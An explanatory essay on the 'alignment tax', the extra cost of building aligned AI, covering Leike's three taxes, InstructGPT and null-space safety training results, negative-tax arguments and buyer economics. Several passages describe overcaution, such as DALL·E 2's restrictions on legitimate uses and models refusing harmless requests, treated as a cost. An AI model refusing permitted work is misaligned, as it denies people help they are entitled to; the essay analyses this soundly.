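# The alignment tax: lowering the cost of aligned AI, paying it, or choosing who decides

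## What the alignment tax is and the two ways of dealing with it

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an AI system that tries to do what people want, compared with one that does not. This cost may be money, researchers' time, computing, a later release or a system that does its job less well. It matters because developers compete. If an aligned system is more expensive, released later or worse at its job, a company has a commercial reason to leave the alignment out, and customers have a reason to buy from a company that does.

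There are three strategies for dealing with the alignment tax. Technical work can reduce the tax until few developers would mind it. Developers and buyers can come to accept it through persuasion, agreement or law. Or people who care about the long-term future can take positions where they decide whether to accept it. Money and talent are limited, so the choice between these strategies matters. That choice depends on how large the tax is, whether it grows as AI becomes more capable, and whether one company can bear it while its rivals do not.

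According to *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* (2022), the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Yudkowsky's version, in a 2017 essay, was about the development time that alignment would add.

### What "aligned" means

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now usually called intent alignment. He compares the system to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. If the assistant buys apples believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because alignment here concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who knew H preferred oranges but bought apples for their own purposes would be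 unaligned, however competent.

This narrow definition helps when counting costs. Developers spend heavily on making their systems more knowledgeable and skilful, and would do so even if nobody worried about alignment. The alignment tax excludes that spending and covers only what it takes to make systems try to do the right thing.

Christiano concedes that his definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody has settled how words like "motive" apply to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective that its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even harder to define. The alignment tax is therefore imprecise too, since nobody can measure exactly what it takes to achieve a property that nobody can reliably detect. Any measured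 figure applies to a particular training method that researchers believe brings a system closer to alignment.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment more broadly, as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. On that definition, a chatbot that refuses to help a user build a bioweapon is acting as an aligned system, and the legitimate requests it refuses by mistake count toward the tax. The phrase "safety tax" often covers this wider set of losses, though some authors use it as a synonym for "alignment tax". Two estimates of "the tax" may therefore cover different things.

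### From no tax to a maximal one

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses no performance by aligning the system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so developers must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. The contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

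At the upper end, an infinite tax means there is no way to make the system safe. At the lower end, as *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* points out, a developer may face a tax close to zero because other researchers have already done the work of making the safety features easy to include. The argument that nobody would deploy an unaligned system at zero tax holds only if the tax is zero in every respect. If the aligned system performs just as well but arrives a year late, the delay is itself a tax, and the developer still has a reason to cut the work short.

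The tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment makes the system more useful or cheaper, so nobody needs to be persuaded to adopt it. Whether a given case counts as negative depends on the baseline. A language model fresh from its first training on text merely continues whatever passage it receives. Most customers will prefer a version trained to follow instructions, so alignment training looks like a gain over the raw model. But a competitor could sell a model trained to be as useful as possible with no regard to safety, and compared with that model, the same training might well look like a loss.

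### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, which in LessWrong's account means that the relevant actors, such as corporations and governments, are willing to bear the extra costs and to hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax divides paying into persuading individual actors and helping groups coordinate so that their members can pay together.

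Researchers can reduce the tax in two ways. One is to work on algorithms that are easier to align, perhaps because humans can readily interpret their beliefs and how they make decisions. These "alignable" algorithms may perform worse than the alternatives, so researchers would need to advance them faster than the rest of the field until they become competitive, meaning that they perform and cost about the same as unaligned ones. The other way is to start from the algorithms that already perform best and look for ways to align them.

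An actor chooses the aligned system when the alignment tax is no larger than its willingness to pay, meaning the largest tax it would accept. LessWrong describes the aim of reducing the tax as getting the additional cost low enough that developers would be willing to pay it. Suppose that alignment adds 30% to the cost of running a system and the developer would accept 10%. Research could close the gap by cutting the tax to 10%, or persuasion could close it by raising the developer's limit to 30%. Neither approach has to succeed completely, because the gap also closes if research cuts the tax to 20% and persuasion raises the limit to 20%.

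Technical work that makes alignment cheaper counts as reducing the tax, while getting developers and buyers to accept the cost, whether through argument, industry agreement or regulation, counts as paying it. Choosing who decides has no category of its own in either forum's summary. It fits best under paying because it also raises the willingness to pay, though it does this by changing whose willingness counts rather than by changing anyone's opinion. The fit is imperfect because a person in charge of a laboratory's budget can also spend it on research that reduces the tax.

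Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers a recent version of the same division and shows where it can fail. It separates better safety technology, which provides more safety for each unit of usefulness given up, from a larger "safety budget", the amount of usefulness that the developer will give up. The idea of a budget works for a developer who shares one's worries but has a competitor a year behind. It also works where safety-minded employees can win concessions up to a fixed limit by threatening to quit, since they will choose the measures that do the most good within that limit. But a company under pressure from regulators, the public or ill-informed staff will adopt whatever satisfies them, and may neglect an effective measure that sacrifices little usefulness because nobody influential has asked for it. A company's willingness to give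 up a lot of usefulness for safety in general therefore does not guarantee that it will adopt alignment measures. The post argues this from incentives and offers no measurements, but the point is hard to dismiss, and it applies much more to paying the alignment tax than to reducing it.

### Three taxes, and a unit for one of them

So far the tax has figured as one quantity. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the turn of 2023, when he led alignment work at OpenAI, breaks it into three:

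- The performance tax is the loss of ability that alignment causes. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability.
- The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computing, payment to the people who rate its answers.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

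Leike thinks most of the development cost does not depend on the size of the model, so a developer can spread it over a large system and many customers. A performance tax recurs every time somebody uses the system. Delay comes from steps that must happen in order. The developer has to collect human ratings before training on them, and train before testing the result, so spending more money can only partly reduce the delay.

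A drop in a test score is hard to compare with a financial cost, so Leike proposes converting it into extra computing. If the aligned model must use T% more computing when answering to bring its performance from Z′ back up to Z, the tax is T%. One simple way to use the extra computing is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model must always produce two answers where the unaligned model produces one, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

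In his next example, the model needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks, and he mistakenly puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. The unaligned model also has to produce one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra, and the tax is 3 × 10% = 30%. The average over all tasks confirms this: nine tenths need one answer and one tenth need four, which averages 1.3 answers per task. In general, needing n answers on a fraction p of tasks makes the tax p × (n − 1). The method that gave 40% would have put the tax in the first example at 200%.

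Leike says little about the measure's limits. It covers one capability at a time, so a model can have a high tax on translation and none on arithmetic. It leaves out the work of picking the best answer. It also assumes that more attempts will recover the performance lost to alignment, which is false if the aligned model refuses a request every time. Leike does count excessive caution as a performance tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder, and extra sampling would not have removed that tax. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways too.

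How much each tax matters depends on what the system is for. In a crowded market, Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch suppliers easily. A developer might well accept a much larger tax on an AI system that does alignment research and sells nothing. If the system's computing would cost 1% of the next AI model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the budget, for a total of 11%. This holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the present one's, since otherwise the taxes compound. Delay remains serious even here, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of capabilities, the only option left is to slow or pause AI development, which would take very difficult coordination.

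Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier made a similar division, based on how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. Performance and date correspond to Leike's performance and time-to-deployment taxes. Cost covers the development tax and also running costs, and Leike converts lost performance into running costs. Kokotajlo adds that which kind matters depends on how events unfold. If one project's AI could improve itself so fast that its owners gained control of the future, a rival system twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually across several decades, the date hardly matters, and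 performance and cost determine which systems succeed.

### Why the word "tax" misleads

No authority levies the alignment tax. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, warns in its textbook that the term doesn't refer to a government policy, and LessWrong adds that the burden isn't only financial. Developers can forgo alignment without breaking any rule unless a law or contract requires it.

The tax metaphor also obscures who is harmed when a developer declines to pay. A company that skips alignment saves the whole cost, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an external cost, and pollution is the standard example. A pollution tax charges the polluter for harm done to others, whereas the alignment tax is the cost of preventing harm, like the price of a filter on a factory chimney.

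Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion, including $10 billion for the developer. Alignment work that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1% is then worth $4 billion to the world and $0.4 billion to the developer. If the work costs $1 billion, it is worth doing for the world as a whole, but a developer considering only its own interest will not do it.

External costs can even make partial success at alignment harmful, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would ruin the developer too, and it can release a very safe one without much risk. But a system between these extremes can be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it and still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose the possible catastrophe is the same as before, and a release would earn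 the developer $1 billion and benefit the world, developer included, by $2 billion. At a 15% chance of catastrophe, the developer expects to lose $1.5 billion and holds the system back. If alignment work lowers the chance to 5%, the developer's expected loss falls to $0.5 billion and it releases the system. The world then takes on an expected loss of $5 billion for $2 billion of benefit. Cheaper alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a safer world if developers stop once their own risk is tolerable.

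The pressure to skimp does not come only from external costs. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, points out in a comment on the EA Forum that a race to the bottom can happen even when each competitor endangers only itself, because it can be rational to accept a greater risk of harm to keep up in a close contest. He grants that external costs can make such a race much worse.

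## The case for lowering the cost by technical work

The argument for technical work is that if researchers find a way to align AI systems at almost no cost, developers who care about safety will use it and their rivals will copy it. Even developers who don't care about safety will have no reason to leave it out, so nobody needs to convince them that AI is dangerous. A published method also remains available after a change of leadership, whereas a new legislature can repeal a safety law and a board can dismiss a cautious chief executive.

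Rivals do copy inexpensive alignment methods, at least when those methods also improve the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, all the major laboratories use RLHF, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment, because they couldn't compete without it. The post offers no survey of developers, but RLHF's spread is hard to dispute. It shows that developers adopt alignment methods that make money. A developer indifferent to alignment has no reason to adopt a method that earns nothing, even if it costs nothing.

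Few methods cost nothing, because somebody has to install the method, check that it works and keep it working when the next model arrives. One commenter on *against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, a 2023 blog post reposted on LessWrong, notes that "extra steps that you have to get right" make the job harder even for a developer with no competitors. Other obstacles to adoption may remain even when the cost is low. Redwood Research's point about incentives applies here, since a company that adopts whatever satisfies its critics may pass over an effective, low-cost measure that no critic has asked for.

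Rivals that copy a technique such as RLHF may also choose not to use it for safety. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and a developer can tell them to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* doubts that this would make the model less capable and suspects it would make it more capable.

The claim that technical results can be shared holds up better. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), whose method appears below, took a training algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published, used it on models released by Meta and Alibaba, and put its own code online. It needed no agreement between those companies. But a rival that reads a published method still needs the human ratings, the engineering skill and evidence that the method works on its newest models, and whoever has these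 may keep them secret. Technical results stay available whoever is in power, but the people in charge still decide whether to use them, and how strictly.

### Better algorithms to align, or better ways to align the algorithms

Christiano's two research routes, advancing algorithms that are easy to align and making existing algorithms alignable, carry different economic risks.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* favours "prosocial" systems, which are an example of the first route. Such a system would predict how its actions affect other agents and give weight to their interests in every decision. Concern for others would be part of how the system works, so developers wouldn't have to add restrictions afterwards. The post proposes this as a research direction and doesn't claim that anyone has built such a system that can compete with ordinary language models.

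Any such design has to catch up with a standard design that keeps improving. Suppose an alignable design needs four times as much computing as the standard one for the same performance, and the industry halves the standard design's needs every year. If researchers also halve the alignable design's needs every year, it will always need four times as much. If they cut its needs by two-thirds each year, it will catch up in about three and a half years, but they have to do this with a small fraction of the industry's money.

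RLHF is an example of the second route, as are the two methods described next. Researchers take the kind of model that performs best and change how they train it, so they benefit from everybody else's progress. The risk is that the industry picks its algorithms without considering how easy they are to align. If it moves to a new design, researchers may have to redo some of the alignment work.

### InstructGPT: mixing the old training back in

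OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case of researchers measuring an alignment tax in a language model and then reducing it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to other prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

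In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage; and on translation from French to English. The training had rewarded good answers to the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers sent, and did little to preserve abilities those prompts didn't require.

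To repair the loss, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of GPT-3's original training back in. The model was now learning to maximise this quantity, where E stands for an average:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The next term penalizes drift by comparing π(y|x), the probability the model now gives to the answer, with π₀(y|x), the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty. The last term is the repair, which rewards the model for still assigning high probability to z, a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The weight γ sets the strength of this reward, and setting it to zero gives the version that suffered the losses.

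The mixing improved scores on every benchmark that had fallen, and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Increasing β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, was a simpler remedy, but it sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the DROP or SQuAD scores.

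The development tax was also small. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, although this figure excludes the contractors' pay and the experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", and considered their results good news for RLHF in that respect.

InstructGPT's inexpensive alignment training mostly taught it to follow instructions. The training put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request could lead to harm, and the finished model usually did as it was told. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. This still counts as alignment on Christiano's definition, because the model is trying to do what its operator wants. But customers would have paid for a model that follows instructions anyway, so InstructGPT is weak evidence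 about the cost of safety properties that customers don't want.

### Null-space projection: keeping safety training away from other abilities

In InstructGPT's training, the reward and the pretraining text favor different changes to the model, and the developer chooses how much weight to give each. Null-space projection is an attempt to avoid this compromise by allowing only changes that preserve the model's other abilities.

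Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each task has a loss, which measures how badly the model does, and a gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged, like walking along a hillside without going up or down. A model with billions of parameters has an enormous number of such directions.

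Let θ be the parameters, L the loss on a general task such as arithmetic, and g its gradient. Let s be the gradient of the safety loss, and s′ what remains of s after removing the part that lies along g. If training takes a small step of size η against s′, then:

L(θ − ηs′) ≈ L(θ) − η g·s′

g·s′ = 0, so L(θ − ηs′) ≈ L(θ)

To a first approximation, the step leaves the loss on the general task unchanged. It still improves safety, because s·s′ equals the squared length of s′, which is positive unless s lies entirely along g. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method of this kind that protects several general tasks at once. Gradients change as the model changes, so the method recalculates them at intervals, which adds some computation. The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, and small errors can build up over thousands of steps.

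In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead use the inputs to each layer to constrain safety training. A layer multiplies its inputs K by a table of weights W to give WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on those inputs stays the same. This condition is stricter than the gradient one. A layer's gradient on a task is a combination of the inputs it receives on that task, so any change with ΔK = 0 is also at right angles to the gradient.

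To find the protected inputs, the team ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and recorded what reached each layer. They then restricted safety training to directions that these inputs barely used. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so they set a small threshold and treated directions below it as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate in practice. They did the safety training with reinforcement learning, using another model to judge whether each answer was safe.

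The method was tested on two fairly small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, so a lower score is better. On the other tests, a higher score is better.

| Test (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
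| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |

Qwen lost at most 0.04 percentage points on any of the seven tests of general ability. Llama's largest loss was 2.92 points, on AlpacaEval. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama on safety preferences with a common method without such protection, its GSM8K score fell from 75.44% to 62.55%. Another method, BFPO, preserved Llama's abilities just as well, but Llama still gave harmful answers to 29.73% of SORRY-Bench prompts. The projection lengthened each training step by about 5% for Llama and 8% for Qwen, and was faster than the usual drift penalty.

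These figures are impressive, and developers can apparently strike a much better balance between general ability and safety than before, but they still have to give up some of one to get more of the other. When the team used more examples to decide what to protect, general ability improved and safety got worse, because safety training can't use the protected directions. Changing the threshold had a similar effect.

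The results also leave out some of what matters to a developer. Both models had already been through instruction training, and "safety" here means not giving harmful answers, which is much narrower than intent alignment. None of the 14 benchmarks directly measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so some excess caution could have gone unnoticed. Projection also can't separate a useful ability from a harmful one when both depend on the same knowledge. A model that withholds knowledge useful to both chemists and poisoners has lost an ability, however carefully its developer chose the training steps.

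### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should aim for more than a low tax, because certain alignment techniques make a system more capable and competition will then force everyone to adopt them. Its main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 more useful and better aligned than the raw model OpenAI started with. In the best case the post describes, a technique would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and improve capabilities so much that nobody could build competitive advanced AI without it.

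*against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that a restriction can add value. Training narrows the range of text a raw language model can produce, and a larger share of what remains is useful. Buyers often prefer a reliable product to a more versatile one, so they may pay extra for the restricted version.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* extends the argument to dangerous abilities that nobody wants to buy. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI system kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No company today needs a system that plans that far ahead, so preventing such planning would cost almost nothing. A commenter on the post objects that longer planning is commercially valuable from minutes up to years, so developers have a reason to keep extending it, even if going too far would eventually cost them money. A ban on planning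 for billions of years is cheap because nobody is about to do it, but a limit low enough to matter might be expensive. The objection seems right to me about planning, though other dangerous abilities may have less commercial value.

One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objects that an alignment technique should be compared with other uses of the same money. Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million either on an alignment technique that raises a capability score by 5 points or on ordinary research that raises it by 8. The technique improves the system, but the score ends up 3 points lower than it would have with ordinary research. The post's writers reply that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but such a technique would have to beat every other way of spending the money on those capabilities,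 which is much harder than improving the system.

Another commenter distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work could make today's products more useful while dangerous AI remained much easier to build than safe AI. RLHF's commercial success is evidence about the average effect, but very weak evidence about the difference in difficulty. The post's writers accept the distinction but reply that a technique powerful enough to move developers towards safe systems would still be valuable.

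Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had argued before either post appeared that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable. He pictures a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. In one of his examples, some testing makes a system more capable, because it helps the developers understand what they have built. Beyond a certain point, more testing still makes the system safer but uses staff and computing that could have gone into the next model. Similar trade-offs apply to how often an AI system must wait for human approval, how much money and internet access it has, and how cautiously it interprets laws and social norms.

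Byrnes's argument is compatible with a particular technique having a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that trade-offs remain, and claims only that a good technique can improve the whole range of options. For example, a system might score 60 for usefulness and 20 for safety. A new technique lets its developer choose between 80 for usefulness with 70 for safety, and 90 for usefulness with 40 for safety. Both options beat the old system on both counts, so every developer adopts the technique. But the safer option still carries a tax of 10 points of usefulness, so a developer who cares only about usefulness chooses the other one.

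This makes it less likely that technical work will be enough by itself, but the work is no less valuable. Byrnes wants the tax to be as low as possible because some developers will be tempted to avoid it. More people comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one, even when the same authorities enforce both, because avoiding a tax has drawbacks that a small saving may not outweigh. He rejects a proposal only if its tax is infinite and its safe version would be too weak even to help with safety research.

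### Spending heavily on a few dangerous tasks

Ozzie Gooen pointed out in June 2026 that the usual competitive objection to a high tax assumes the company pays it on everything its AI does. He proposed reserving very expensive, very safe systems for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. The extra cost is then:

overhead = share of tasks × (multiplier − 1)

If the safe system costs 100 times as much and handles 0.1% of tasks, the overhead is 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. Research on methods too expensive for general use may therefore be worth doing, because they might be affordable for the tasks where they matter most.

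However, the overhead depends heavily on the share of tasks sent to the safe system. Gooen speaks of fewer than 1% of tasks, and at 1% the same system adds 99% to the bill, roughly doubling it. To keep the overhead at 10% with that share, the multiplier could be no higher than 11. The formula also assumes that dangerous tasks are no bigger than others. If 0.1% of tasks are dangerous but each uses ten times as much computing as the average task, they make up about 1% of the original bill, and the overhead is again close to 100%.

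Somebody also has to identify the dangerous tasks. Gooen thinks some are obvious, such as developing and deploying the most advanced AI models. He expects customers would use the expensive system for some of the most important cases if a company simply offered it. Companies could also arrange their work so that critical decisions pass through a few steps, much as they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request.

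Customers who choose which tasks justify the extra cost may pick those important to them rather than those dangerous to the world. A bank might pay 100 times as much to protect its own database but nothing extra for a task whose risks fall on strangers. The cost would also fall unevenly. Developing advanced AI is a negligible part of what most businesses do with AI, but it could be a large part of what an AI company does with it. If a tenth of an AI company's own use counted as critical and cost 100 times as much, its total bill would be almost 11 times as large. The companies facing that bill would be the ones competing most closely to build the next model.

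## The case for developers and buyers paying the cost

Research may not eliminate the alignment tax before AI systems become dangerous. Nobody knows when a discovery will come, and even with a good technique, the safest version of a system can be less useful than the most profitable one. If some of the tax remains when a powerful system is ready, developers and buyers will have to accept an aligned version that is weaker, more expensive or later, or the unaligned version will be sold instead.

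Developers willing to bear a large cost for alignment can start now, with methods that already exist. They can test a system for longer, keep it off the internet, make it wait for human approval or decline to release it. These measures are crude and expensive, so developers that will accept only a small cost have to wait for better ones. The case for paying the cost therefore depends on how much developers and buyers will actually give up.

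### How each side pays

A developer that delays a release loses the income it would have earned. One that withholds a feature, such as an AI agent's ability to spend money without asking, loses the customers who wanted it. A developer can also move researchers and computing chips from its next product to safety work, but outsiders struggle to check whether it has done so because no invoice records the move.

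Leike points out that all three of his taxes would deter even a company without rivals. Every day of delay, for example, costs the company revenue from people who would have bought the unaligned version.

Buyers can pay a higher price, accept a system that does less for the usual price, or refuse to buy. A hospital that rejects every available system as unsafe gives up all the help AI could have provided, and that may be a far greater loss than paying a higher price. Its refusal pressures developers only if they learn why they lost the sale.

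### A market in which thirty buyers out of a hundred will pay

Suppose an unaligned system costs 100, an equally capable aligned one costs 115, and sellers charge only what each costs them. Of 100 buyers, 30 would pay up to 20 more for the aligned system, and the other 70 would pay nothing extra. So 30 buy the aligned system, spending 450 more in total, and 70 buy the unaligned one. Everyone, including the 30 who paid more, bears the risk from those 70 unaligned systems.

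How much the thirty achieve depends on the kind of harm. If each unaligned system does a little damage of its own, 30% fewer of them means 30% less damage. But suppose that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe for everybody, and that each unaligned system has an independent 1% chance of causing it. With n unaligned systems in use, the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% for 100 systems and still 51% for 70. At least 90 of the 100 buyers would have to choose the aligned system to bring it below 10%.

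The seventy buyers may understand this perfectly and still not switch. If one of them did, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about half a percentage point. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each buyer 1,000. Switching then costs that buyer 15 and saves them an expected 5, although it saves the hundred buyers an expected 500 in total. Convincing the seventy that AI is dangerous won't change their decisions unless each of them also cares about what happens to the other 99 buyers.

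The price of 115 also depends on enough people buying to share the fixed cost of development. Suppose the extra 15 is made up of 5 for running the aligned system and 10 for development, which costs 1,000 in total, split among all hundred buyers. If only thirty buy, each one's share of development rises to about 33 and the extra cost to about 38, far more than the 20 they would accept, so nobody buys the aligned system. A minority willing to pay extra can keep an aligned product on the market only if there are enough of them to cover the fixed costs, or if somebody else covers them.

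The developer could cover the whole cost and sell the aligned system at 100. All hundred buyers could then have it without paying extra, and the developer would lose 1,500. It would need profits from another product or very patient investors to absorb that loss. A rival that skips alignment would have 15 more per customer to spend on its next model.

### Buyers with selfish reasons to pay

Buyers have a self-interested reason to pay more for an aligned system if an unaligned one would harm them. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a company's records or send its customer list to a competitor. If a company expects accidents to cost it 25 with the unaligned system and 5 with the aligned one, the aligned system saves it 20 and is worth buying even at a price 15 higher. But the company has no such reason to pay for a precaution that protects only outsiders.

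Insurance can turn some of the risk to outsiders into a cost for the buyer if the law makes the buyer liable for it. An insurer can then charge customers with safer systems less, but the discount will be no larger than the claims the insurer expects to avoid. If alignment reduces expected claims from 12 to 4, the insurer can take about 8 off the premium, which is roughly half of the extra 15.

No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that ruined a country, so premiums won't reflect that risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge AI developers fees that rise with the risk they create. The fees could make developers pay for safety in advance, but someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

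Governments are also large customers, and they have more reason than private companies to count harm to the public as a loss. A national health service could create a market for aligned systems by requiring alignment in every contract. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests how much a whole society might rationally pay. It models a planner who wants the best for everyone and faces a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause immediate extinction. The planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove that risk. A more risk-averse planner would either give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build such AI.

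A real purchasing department works within a budget and is accountable for its own services, so it won't behave like that planner. Some may even pay for fewer restrictions. An army, for example, may consider it a defect if a system refuses certain orders.

### What people say they would pay

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that led to mistakes. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most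 of whom also preferred stricter regulation even if it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

Respondents pay nothing for their answers, and the questions concern rules for everyone rather than a purchase. In the market above, any of the seventy could sensibly vote for a rule that makes all hundred buyers choose the aligned system, because it would cost that voter 15 and remove a 51% chance of losing 1,000. Without the rule, the same person would keep buying the unaligned system. So polls like these are better evidence of support for a law than of demand for a more expensive product.

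Choice experiments resemble a purchase more closely because every option has a price. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user saw six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether the provider's employees might read the user's conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

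The method puts a dollar value on a feature by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of the price. An extra dollar a month lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about 1 percentage point, and a guarantee that nobody would read the conversations raised it by 11.6 points. Zou estimated the guarantee's value at $11.20 a month, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Freedom from sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and a promise not to train on conversations was worth $2.97.

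These are large sums for a single feature, but they probably overstate what people would pay for alignment. Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so the figures reflect only people who were willing to take one. Privacy also protects the person who pays for it, while much of the benefit of alignment goes to strangers. The most valued feature could make alignment harder, because it limits reading by humans, who can notice when a model misbehaves.

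Other research gives much lower figures. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 each for personal finance and physical health, and $2 for mental health. Zou's respondents put a higher price on one privacy guarantee than these respondents did on an entire service. The samples and questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the dollar amounts depend heavily on how researchers ask.

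*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* suggests another way for developers to make money from a safer product. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but they didn't offer significantly larger amounts. The odds ratio for monthly payments was 1.52, so one more unit of trust would raise a 50% chance of paying to about 60%. If alignment makes people trust a product, the developer may earn more by attracting new customers than by charging existing ones extra. This assumes that trust causes people to pay, but people who already like AI may be both more trusting and more willing to spend money on it.

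In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service wouldn't leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount, and people who used the service tended to bid more than the label was worth. Real labels may not attract such bids, according to the study, because few can remove all uncertainty.

Alignment is even harder to certify than data security because no test can reliably establish what a system is trying to do. The seller of an unaligned system can give the same assurances as the seller of an aligned one, and buyers who can't tell the two systems apart have little reason to pay extra for either.

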